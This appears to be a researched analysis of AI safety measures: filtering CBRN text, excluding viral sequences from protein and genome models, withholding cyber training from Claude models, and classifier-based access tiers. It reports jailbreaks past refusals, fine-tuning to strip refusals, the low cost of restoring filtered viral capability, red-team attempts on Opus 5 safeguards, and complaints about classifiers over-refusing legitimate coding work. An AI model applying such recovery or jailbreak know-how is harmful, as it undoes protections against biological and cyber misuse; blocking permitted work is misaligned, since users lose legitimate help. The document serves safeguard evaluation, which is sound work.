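Wei reported mixed results from broader filtering. More research might have improved them, but Wei thought success would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make the model much less useful to scientists. Anthropic was unsure whether the reduction in risk would justify that loss.

The first of O'Brien's two answers concerns what replaces the removed text. In *Deep Ignorance*, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had tried this, or fine-tuning on safe data afterwards to repair the damage. Replacement should help a model keep its general biology knowledge, but it can't preserve knowledge that is both useful to a vaccine researcher and too dangerous to leave in.

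O'Brien's other answer deals with that knowledge by splitting the model in two. The developer pretrains one model on filtered data and then makes two versions:

- The general version goes through ordinary post-training and serves more than 99% of users. O'Brien suggested that it might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD.
- The restricted version first receives further pretraining on the removed documents and other sensitive scientific text. Only registered users, such as biologists, can use it.

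The proposal is technically realistic, since filtered models can learn the missing subject with enough further training. The developer would have to train and test a second time, and the restricted weights would still be worth stealing. Most importantly, the proposal assumes that few people need the removed knowledge. That is plausible for a narrow filter, but Wei argued that narrow filters did too little. If a filter must remove a large part of chemistry and biology to work, many more students, doctors and engineers will need the restricted version, and the developer will have to vet them all.

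Anthropic already makes a similar split at deployment by exempting vetted users from certain classifier blocks. This approach needs only one set of weights, and Anthropic can change a user's access without further training. O'Brien's version adds protection if someone jailbreaks the general model or steals its weights.

#### Models with tools can look things up

Wei expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried filtering "this kind of data as well", but filtering did not give the company enough assurance against misuse. It is unclear whether Wei used "this kind of data" to mean training examples of models doing research or the material that models find when they search.

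This is Wei's strongest point, and O'Brien's reply did little to answer it beyond asking whether Anthropic's tests involved agents. *Deep Ignorance* had already found that filtered models could use hazardous information in a prompt. To prevent this, a developer has to train the model not to use such information or monitor what it does. Monitoring can fail and someone could steal the weights, so even good monitoring does not remove the need for filtering, though some people conclude that it does.

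Tools matter so much to Anthropic's decision for a reason shown in one of its own trials, in which small groups spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a bioweapon. Groups with ordinary internet access scored an average of 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. The model could search the web for them, so a filter would have had to make a difference even when the model could look up the missing facts.

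The trial also suggests that filtering might help. Both groups had the internet, so Opus 4 must have added something beyond access to web pages. Some of that was probably skill at finding and connecting information, which a CBRN filter would mostly leave intact. Some may have been specialist knowledge of what to look for and how to spot mistakes, and a filter could reduce that knowledge. The trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

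#### What would settle it

Wei concluded that Anthropic's classifiers gave strong protection and were easier to adapt to new threats and jailbreaks than filtering was. Wei thought filtering might make more sense for subjects with few legitimate uses, or for research papers on how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, which a developer may not want in its models' training data.

O'Brien accepted that it would be hard to remove knowledge precisely with simple filtering, but thought there was too little public evidence to rule it out. EleutherAI and another research group, Geodesic Research, wanted to measure how filtering's effects change as models grow, but lacked the computing power. A frontier developer could easily supply it, since training one *Deep Ignorance* model took less than 1% of the chip time OpenAI spent on gpt-oss-120b. If Anthropic has already run such experiments,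 publishing the results would take even fewer resources.

Wei and O'Brien also had different kinds of models in mind. O'Brien agreed that reasonable people could disagree about the trade-off for a closed model like Claude, which has other safeguards. But a developer that publishes its weights can't rely on classifiers, the alternative Wei prefers.

### Thinking Machines' decision to release Inkling

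Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) explains how the company decided to publish the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small. Because neither is among the world's most capable models, the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that from open-weight models people could already download.

Thinking Machines tested what the models knew about CBRN weapons and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. It gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous CBRN and cyber capabilities. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. The results were similar to those of existing open models, and the company concluded that releasing them was unlikely to add material risk.

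This fine-tuning test was less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training its models to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be as good at biology as possible. The Inkling test is therefore weaker evidence of what an attacker with specialist data could achieve.

The comparison with existing models also changes as developers release new ones. OpenAI began its assessment of gpt-oss by comparing it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Before it had finished, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which made gpt-oss look less of an advance. Now that gpt-oss is public, later developers can compare their models with it, which could lead to the gradual escalation that Wallace and colleagues warned about. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss could reach its High threshold, which does not depend on what competitors release. Thinking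 Machines accepts that matching existing models is not sufficient evidence of safety, and says that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

Filtering could become part of that approach. Thinking Machines hypothesises that much dangerous biology depends on specific findings, such as protocols, conditions and reagents, which a model learns from particular documents rather than works out itself. If so, a developer could withhold those documents from training without affecting most users. The company cites *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's 2025 experiment as early support, but acknowledges that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge, and that there may be no clear line between dangerous and ordinary science.

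Wei reported that narrow filtering had little effect, which is some evidence against this hypothesis, although Anthropic's filter may have missed important documents. Thinking Machines does not say in the post whether it filtered CBRN text out of Inkling's training data.

### Google, Meta and Chinese open-weight models

Maiwald and colleagues cite the technical reports for Llama 3 and Gemma 3 as examples of developers filtering out dual-use information. Those reports describe the filtering in much broader terms. Meta removed websites likely to contain unsafe content or large amounts of personal data, along with known adult sites. Google filtered to reduce unsafe output and to remove personal and other sensitive data. Either company might count weapons information as unsafe or sensitive, but these descriptions don't establish that it did. Safety filters don't always cover weapons information,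 and those in the Beam report do not yet do so.

OpenAI's tests of three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, provide some indirect evidence about filtering. Once OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals, all three seemed able, without web browsing, to put together information on every stage of creating a biological threat. Any filtering their developers did left a good deal of relevant knowledge in the weights. These are 2025 models, and their successors may differ.

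### Chemical and nuclear knowledge

The public evidence on CBRN filtering is mostly about biology. OpenAI called its gpt-oss filter a CBRN filter, but the five tests listed in the model card's section on biological and chemical risk all concern biology, so they cannot show whether the filter removed any chemical, radiological or nuclear knowledge.

Anthropic's testing was similarly uneven when it released Claude Opus 4. It did not run its own chemical-weapons evaluations and relied partly on analysis by UK and US government institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic has worked since February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The agency shares only high-level results with Anthropic, which does not publish them.

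Wei's post was about chemical and biological weapons, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic filters nuclear text. Filtering may be easier to justify for nuclear text than for biology, since detailed weapon designs have fewer civilian uses than virology. But developers would struggle to write or test a precise filter without access to classified information, and outsiders would find it even harder to check one.

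### Why the choice depends on who holds the weights

The benefit of filtering depends on which other safeguards remain once someone has access to the model.

| How someone gets the model | What the developer still controls | What filtering adds |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own service | Classifiers, monitoring, accounts and updates | A further barrier if a jailbreak gets through |
| Through a hosted fine-tuning service | Monitoring, guardrails and the power to revoke access | More, because users can train away refusals |
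| By downloading published weights | Nothing | Most of the protection that remains |
| By stealing closed weights | Nothing | Most of the protection that remains |

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers retrain a model while the provider keeps the weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, sees it as a stage between ordinary access and full release.

Filtering hazardous knowledge out of a closed model sacrifices some scientific usefulness for protection that matters mainly when other safeguards fail. Anthropic's decision is reasonable if its classifiers are as good as it believes and its weights stay secure, but it is harder to justify if a state could steal the weights. EleutherAI argues in *Deep Ignorance* that methods that only suppress knowledge are plausible only where users have to go through an interface the developer monitors, which users of an open model can avoid.

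OpenAI used CBRN filters on GPT-4o, a closed model, which shows that developers can combine filtering with classifiers. Running a filter costs little compared with training, so the main drawback is the knowledge the model loses. A developer can use a narrow filter and still rely on classifiers for most of its protection.

Filtering an open-weight model does little to stop an attacker who can get the same knowledge from an equally capable open model. OpenAI found that on most biology tests some existing open model already came close to gpt-oss, which limits what its filter could have achieved even if it worked perfectly. Filtering would do the most good in an open-weight model that is clearly ahead of every other open model in biology. But the developer would have to decide on the filter before pretraining, when it could only guess how far ahead the finished model would be.

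## Leaving viral sequences out of biological models

Protein and genome models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a genome as a string of the four DNA letters. Meta trained ESM-2, a family of protein models, to predict hidden letters in millions of proteins. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, a genome model, to predict the next letter of DNA. A model that predicts well has learned patterns found in sequences that work in living things, so scientists use these models to predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a mutation or design new sequences.

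*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes the usual way of dividing the risk: chatbots could give novices access to dangerous knowledge, while biological models, such as protein and genome models, could help experts design more dangerous pathogens. Developers usually publish the weights of biological models, so they cannot rely on monitoring or account checks. Their standard safeguard is to leave viral sequences out of the training data.

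Hazardous data is much easier to identify in biological sequence databases than in text. Public databases record which species each sequence came from, so a developer can remove a group of viruses by name instead of training a classifier. But the labels can be incomplete. Maiwald and colleagues had to add three hantaviruses by hand in their protein-model study because the database listed no human host for them, although they cause human disease. Labels also record a sequence's origin rather than its function, so removing viruses by name leaves in some proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones.

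### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

Hayes and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, and describe the method in the supplement to their paper on ESM3. They began with about 4 million sequences that the UniProt database labels as viral and that resemble almost nothing except other viral sequences. They added sequences from organisms on the US government's Select Agents and Toxins List, then removed the 10.6 million training sequences that closely matched either set. This was a small part of the collection, and the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* lists 2.78 billion natural proteins in the data that remained. They also deleted 14% of the keywords that users can include in prompts, to stop the model from following requests about viruses and toxins.

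Hayes and colleagues called the filter a precaution, reasoning that a protein model's performance on a sequence depends on how many similar sequences it trained on. To check, they trained an unfiltered model with the same amount of compute and compared how well each model's predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect. On viral proteins, the filter cut the correlation from 0.28 to 0.17, about what a standard table of common amino-acid substitutions achieves. The correlation on other proteins barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. However, the model's accuracy in predicting the shapes of viral proteins fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, probably because much of what it learns about folding from other proteins also applies to viral ones.

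Evo 2's developers trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025). They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi, but kept phages, which infect bacteria. They did not want an openly shared model to help people manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease.

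Other developers keep viral sequences in their training data. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale using biologically induced sparse attention* describes models trained on human pathogens, and argues that they pose much less risk than Evo because they analyse sequences instead of generating them. This is a reasonable point about the models' design, but a model that only analyses sequences could still help someone choose between mutations.

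### Training Evo 2 on the missing viruses

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, and a control version on phages. They then measured perplexity, roughly the number of letters a model is still choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so pure guessing gives a perplexity of 4.

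Perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the 110 training genomes, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 held-out genomes, which was not significantly better than the control's 3.73. Much of the improvement may therefore be memorisation.

In a second test, the models scored mutations in the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2, a virus none of them had trained on. The team checked whether the scores could distinguish mutations that help the virus escape antibodies from those that don't. When given one mutation of each kind, the original model and the control did no better than chance. The version trained on human viruses ranked the pair correctly 59% of the time, and EVEscape, a specialised tool, 80% of the time.

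Boyi Wei, Zora Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that recovery depends on how closely the viruses used for further training are related to those held out. After less than an hour of training on other species from the same genus, using one H100 chip, Evo 2 predicted a held-out species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When the team held out a whole genus, much longer training helped somewhat in one viral family and made no significant difference in another.

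Further training Evo 2 on a wide range of human viruses for 29 chip-hours raised the correlation between its predictions and measured mutation effects from 0.03 to 0.16. This was close to the score of ESM-2, which had no virus filter. Wei and colleagues got nearly the same score without retraining Evo 2, by fitting a simple probe to its activations using several thousand measured mutations. They concluded that the filtered model already contained relevant knowledge. But a probe on a Llama text model that had not trained on DNA sequences reached about two-thirds of that score, so much of Evo 2's probe score presumably came from the examples used to fit the probe. Wei and colleagues also caution that correlations this low are not easy to exploit.

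Neither group had an unfiltered version of Evo 2, so their results don't show how much ability the filter had removed or what share of it came back.

### The ESM-2 study

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and other institutions, published a study with the missing comparison. They trained ESM-2 models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. At every size, they trained one model on unfiltered data and others on data with some viral proteins removed. Each filter, or tier, removes everything the narrower ones remove.

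| Tier | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and close relatives from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Two narrower tiers, for pathogens on official biosecurity control lists and for influenza A, served only as test sets. To save compute, the team trained only unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 versions of the 3-billion-parameter model.

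The models predicted hidden amino acids, the effects of mutations, and contacts (distant parts of a chain that touch when the protein folds). The table shows how tier 1 changed the results on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Rise in loss, hidden amino acids | Change in correlation, mutation effects | Change in accuracy, contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material loss |
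| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

A rise in loss of 0.173 means the model assigns about 16% less probability to the correct amino acid. On non-viral proteins, loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models.

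Filtering has a larger effect on larger models because small models learn little about viruses even from unfiltered data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutation effects (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on non-viral proteins. Results for Evo 2 in *ViroBench* (2026) are consistent with this, as the 40-billion-parameter version scored 27.3% at matching short viral gene sequences, barely above the 1-billion version's 26.9%.

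#### Most of the loss is in one family

Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the added loss in the 3-billion-parameter model with tier 1. The unfiltered model predicted this family best, so its predictions there had the most room to get worse. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the model clearly became worse at predicting mutation effects. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by just 0.018.

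The average therefore overstates the filter's effect for most viruses. In the 650-million-parameter models, pathogens on the control lists, excluding influenza A, contributed only about 5% of the increase in loss, and influenza A contributed 0.3%. The filter had little capability to remove because ESM-2 is relatively poor at modeling viral proteins even without the filter. A stronger protein model might lose more.

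Broader filters worsened performance on viruses more, but with diminishing returns. In the 650-million-parameter models, tier 0 removed 42 times as many sequences as tier 3 but raised viral loss only 1.6 times as much. The narrower filters worsened performance on the families they removed but barely changed it on other viruses. A developer who wants to suppress one family can therefore use a narrow filter, but the filter has to cover every family of concern.

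Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes may be due to chance. They also stopped training after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still widening, so longer training would probably have increased the filter's effect.

### What it costs to put the viruses back

The team then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins that tier 1 had removed. They counted a model as recovered when its average score matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. Recovering the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict hidden amino acids took the most compute, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The range is wide because the team tested this model at only four points during the extra training.

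An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. Maiwald and colleagues assume that training achieves 34% of that, which comes to about 1.21 exaFLOPs an hour:

14 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 12 hours, and 24 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 20 hours

At $4 an hour, the total is $47 to $79, using unrounded figures. The same arithmetic gives the costs for the smaller models, all starting from tier 0.

| Parameters | ExaFLOPs to recover | H100-hours | Cost |
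|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.24–0.36 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 3.4–3.8 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 12–20 | $47–$79 |

Recovery takes more computation in a larger model because each token takes more to process and because the model has a wider gap to close. The 650-million-parameter model needed about 1 billion tokens to recover, roughly three times as many as the 150-million-parameter model. The 3-billion-parameter model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens, so it may have needed more computation than the 650-million-parameter model only because each token takes more.

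The cost stays small because the attacker only has to add what is missing. 1.3 billion tokens is only 0.4% of the amount used in pretraining, and pretraining the largest model would cost about $19,000 at the same prices. Restoring a protein model ten times larger would cost perhaps $500 to $800 if it needed the same number of tokens. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger protein models, but developers would have to build those first.

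The estimate does not include finding the data, which is reasonable because the sequences are in public databases. The species labels that make the filter easy to build also let an attacker identify exactly what to download. The filtered model regained some ability even without viral data. When the team trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measured mutation effects in non-viral proteins, the model closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another.

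An attacker still needs some skill, but less than before. Righetti and colleagues report that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the main part of Black and colleagues' experiment on Evo 2 in a weekend, using a coding agent. The work cost about $760, and the agent did not refuse any requests. As in the original experiment, the improvement on held-out viruses was not statistically significant.

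### Data exclusion as a reason to release weights

Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). This argument is weak when the removed data is public, because even if the published model is poor at viral tasks, anyone with $80 and some technical skill can use that data to improve it.

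A better argument is that the model would add little risk even if the viral sequences were put back in its training data. Righetti and colleagues say this about Evo 2, since other public models already do better than the retrained version on some tasks relevant to misuse. To support this argument, a developer has to test an unfiltered model, or train the filtered one on the removed sequences before release. Hayes and colleagues had an unfiltered version of ESM3-open, and its modest score of 0.28 is better evidence about the risk of the release than the filtered model's 0.17. They also asked outside scientists to review the release, who all judged that its benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

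Exclusion can still be worthwhile as one safeguard among several. It barely reduces non-viral performance, and it hinders attackers who use the model as published. Vaccine researchers lose viral performance too, but they can restore it as easily as an attacker can. The protection would be much stronger if the removed sequences were hard to obtain, which is why some researchers propose restricting access to new pathogen data.

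### What may not carry over to language models

Filtering also had more effect in larger models when Rathi and Radford tested it on text. Recovery may scale differently, however, since the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with size in the protein models but not in Rathi and Radford's language models.

Computing makes up nearly all the cost of attacking a protein model, because anyone can download labelled viral proteins in bulk. It may be only a small part of the cost of attacking a language model, because the attacker also has to collect hazardous text.

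Language models are harder to protect in other ways. The protein models learned little about one viral family from the others, but a language model may work out missing facts from ordinary science. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* could also use hazardous text in a prompt, whereas the ESM-2 models have no way to look things up. Some newer protein models retrieve related sequences while they run, so filtering may work less well on them.

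## Cyber capabilities: leaving out targeted training

Developers can leave viral sequences out of a protein model's training data because public databases label sequences by species. Computer code has no comparable label, and the same program may be used to break into a server or to test its security. For several of its Claude models, Anthropic has instead tried leaving out training exercises in attacking software.

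### Why code is hard to filter

Attackers and defenders study the same material. A programmer who doesn't know how an intruder overflows a memory buffer is more likely to write code that allows it. Even a bug fix reveals the flaw it corrects. In ExploitBench, one of the tests in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, testers give the model a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine along with the patch and ask for a working attack. A filter that removed everything attackers could learn from would have to remove bug fixes too, and a model trained without them would probably be a poor programmer.

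Hacking may also depend less on rare facts than biological work does. Rebuilding a virus requires particular protocols and reagents, whereas attacking a program mostly requires reading code closely, guessing where it breaks, testing the guess and working out why an attempt failed. A model gets practice at all of these skills from ordinary programming.

This argument is plausible, but little direct evidence supports it. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, because the skill is so closely tied to defence. RMU brought WMDP's cybersecurity scores close to chance, so developers can suppress at least the factual part of the skill. But a multiple-choice test of facts doesn't measure well whether a model can break into a network. OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking fits the argument better, since general weaknesses limited the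 model more than a lack of hacking practice did.

Anthropic's models provide a larger test of whether hacking skill comes mainly from general ability. If it does, the skill should rise from one model to the next even when the developer leaves out the exercises that teach it.

### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model's capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

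Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, went on general release the same month. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them without lowering its other abilities. The announcement does not describe these efforts or report how well they worked. According to gentic.news, AISI found that Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of its expert-level hacking puzzles, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. This gap doesn't show that the efforts succeeded, because Opus 4.7 was weaker in general and there was no otherwise identical model trained without them for comparison.

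Anthropic then took the simpler step of withholding cyber-focused training from Opus 4.8, released in May, and Opus 5, released in July, according to Quartz (2026). In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic wrote that it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any cyber skill probably came from general improvements. The word "deliberately" doesn't rule out incidental practice, since ordinary coding exercises involve finding faults, some of which are security flaws.

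Leaving out targeted training is separate from filtering the pretraining data. In describing Opus 5's pretraining data, Anthropic used its standard sentence about deduplication and classification, which does not mention text about hacking. The model was presumably trained on a great deal of such text.

### What Opus 5 learned anyway

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards switched off.

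| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Firefox: trials with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

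In the Firefox test, the model starts from 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in the browser. It has to turn one into an attack that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such an attack, so a successful attack in the test would not be enough to take over a real user's computer.

OSS-Fuzz covers 228 open-source projects. The model gets fully patched software and no clues about particular flaws, so remembering a published bug report is of limited use. Scores run from 0.2 for crashing the program to 1.0 for taking control of what it does next. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-step attack. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private.

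The most informative comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because Anthropic withheld cyber training from both. In eight weeks, the number of working Firefox exploits rose sixfold and the number of complete ExploitBench exploits rose from 2 to 99. General improvements evidently carry over to hacking quickly, so leaving out cyber training did not keep the skill near its earlier level.

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was much worse at exploiting them. OSS-Fuzz provides better evidence about finding flaws, since the Firefox test supplies the crashes. The Firefox results show the gap in exploitation more clearly. When Mythos 5 achieved at least partial success, it went on to produce a working exploit 98% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

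### Did withholding the training cause the gap?

SecurityWeek's reporter, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, understood Anthropic to be saying that the gap was intentional. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, also attributes the model's weakness at cyber offence partly to the lack of targeted training.

The Opus 5 card provides some support for this. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability, on which Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. If two models are about equally capable overall and one is far better at writing exploits, something more specific than general ability must explain the gap.

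The training could explain that, but so could the size of the model. Mythos 5 costs twice as much to use as Opus 5 and is probably larger, and a larger model may be better at long, intricate problems in ways that an average over benchmarks doesn't show. The developer could separate the two explanations by training a second version of Opus 5 with the exploit-writing exercises. This would cost far less than producing the pairs of models needed to test a pretraining filter, because the developer would repeat only the later stages of training.

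The gap was also much smaller when the task was to attack a whole network. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, and Anthropic reproduced its findings in the card:

- "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to gentic.news.
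- "Doing Life" is similar but has basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model AISI had tested, though on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models.
- "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both failed to complete it, and only Mythos Preview had succeeded, in 3 of 10 attempts.

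AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they had a way in. Its simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can probably make substantial progress without writing a difficult new exploit. Many real companies have the same weaknesses. Withholding the training may therefore have done little to protect small businesses from ordinary criminals, and more to protect the makers of well-defended software such as browsers. The simulations had no active defenders, so they don't show how the models would do against an alert security team.

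Industrial systems might be an exception to the argument against filtering. Attacking them plausibly requires specialised equipment knowledge that few programmers need, so a filter could remove it with little harm to a model's general programming ability. The results from "Cooling Tower" are consistent with this, but AISI drew no strong conclusion from them. A model could also look up the filtered knowledge in equipment manuals, as it can look up filtered biology in papers.

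### Opus 5.5 catches up

The difference between Anthropic's general and restricted models did not last. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it found substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its model card.

Opus 5.5 solved 67.6% of the challenges on CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5, according to the Japanese security news report *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026). Opus 5 had scored 33.7% in July, so the two rounds of testing must have differed, and only scores from the same round are comparable.

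It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld cyber training from Opus 5.5. According to the executive summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had not specifically trained that model for cyber tasks, but the corresponding passage about Opus 5.5 has no such statement. Either general improvements closed the whole gap in two months despite the withheld training, or Anthropic abandoned the measure for a model it sells to the public. In both cases, withholding training no longer keeps Anthropic's general models behind its restricted ones.

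Cheaper models are improving just as fast. Anthropic had not optimized Claude Sonnet 5 for cyber skill either, and it solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges in the July round. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, came out in September, and Anthropic considers its cyber capabilities comparable to those of Opus 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*).

### One model with two levels of access

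Anthropic now relies mainly on controlling who can use its models' cyber capabilities. It introduced this arrangement in June with two products that share the same underlying model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone, and when its safeguards flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government.

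Opus 5 has similar safeguards. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model. Whether an exchange is blocked depends on both results. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long tasks in which the model works on its own, because these could enable large-scale abuse.

Anthropic allows or blocks an activity depending on what it is mostly used for. Anyone can use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers often lack the source code. It also blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a client's systems with permission. Professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have some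 of these blocks removed.

A developer could not draw this line with a pretraining filter, because knowledge of how memory errors work is useful on both sides of it. Classifiers can at least take into account what the user is asking the model to do.

Opus 5's safeguards held up well in tests before release. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours trying to get past them and completed one harmful task, using prompts that Anthropic did not expect to work on other tasks. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and also completed none. These results are encouraging, but criminals will collectively spend far more time on a popular model than these two companies did.

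Withholding training can still be useful after newer models have become capable at cyber tasks without it, because a company can keep an older model as a fallback. SecurityWeek reports that in Anthropic's own apps, requests to Opus 5 that the classifiers flag go to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifiers on Opus 4.8 catch a much smaller share of harmful requests, so its weakness at writing exploits is part of the protection. Many cyber tasks given to Opus 5.5 also go to Opus 4.8, and higher-risk ones given to Sonnet 5.5 go to Sonnet 5.

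Anthropic relies more on its classifiers with each new model. In tests without these safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic temporarily widened the safety margin, so more harmless requests will be blocked until it can improve the classifiers' accuracy.

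### What defenders lose

A security team can object to both measures, for different reasons. Classifiers interfere with legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The developer paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a coding benchmark without cyber tasks. The two models have identical weights, so the safeguards probably caused the gap. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people who never write code.

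Complaints about refusals also rose in the month that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with new safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, counts 35 user reports of unwarranted refusals by Anthropic's coding tool that month, the most on record. This is a small number for a widely used product, and the reports may concern many kinds of refusals.

Anthropic can respond to such complaints by adjusting the classifiers. It expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, partly because they no longer blocked the search for flaws in source code.

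Withheld training is harder to adjust for approved users than blocks are. The Cyber Verification Program can remove the blocks on Opus 5, but it cannot give the model Mythos 5's skill at writing exploits. Defenders also need that skill. Penetration testers depend on it for their work, and a team with 500 possible flaws and time to fix 20 wants to know which ones an attacker could use. Writing an exploit is the most convincing way to find out. With Fable and Mythos, by contrast, approved users get the full ability and everyone else gets a restricted version of the same model.

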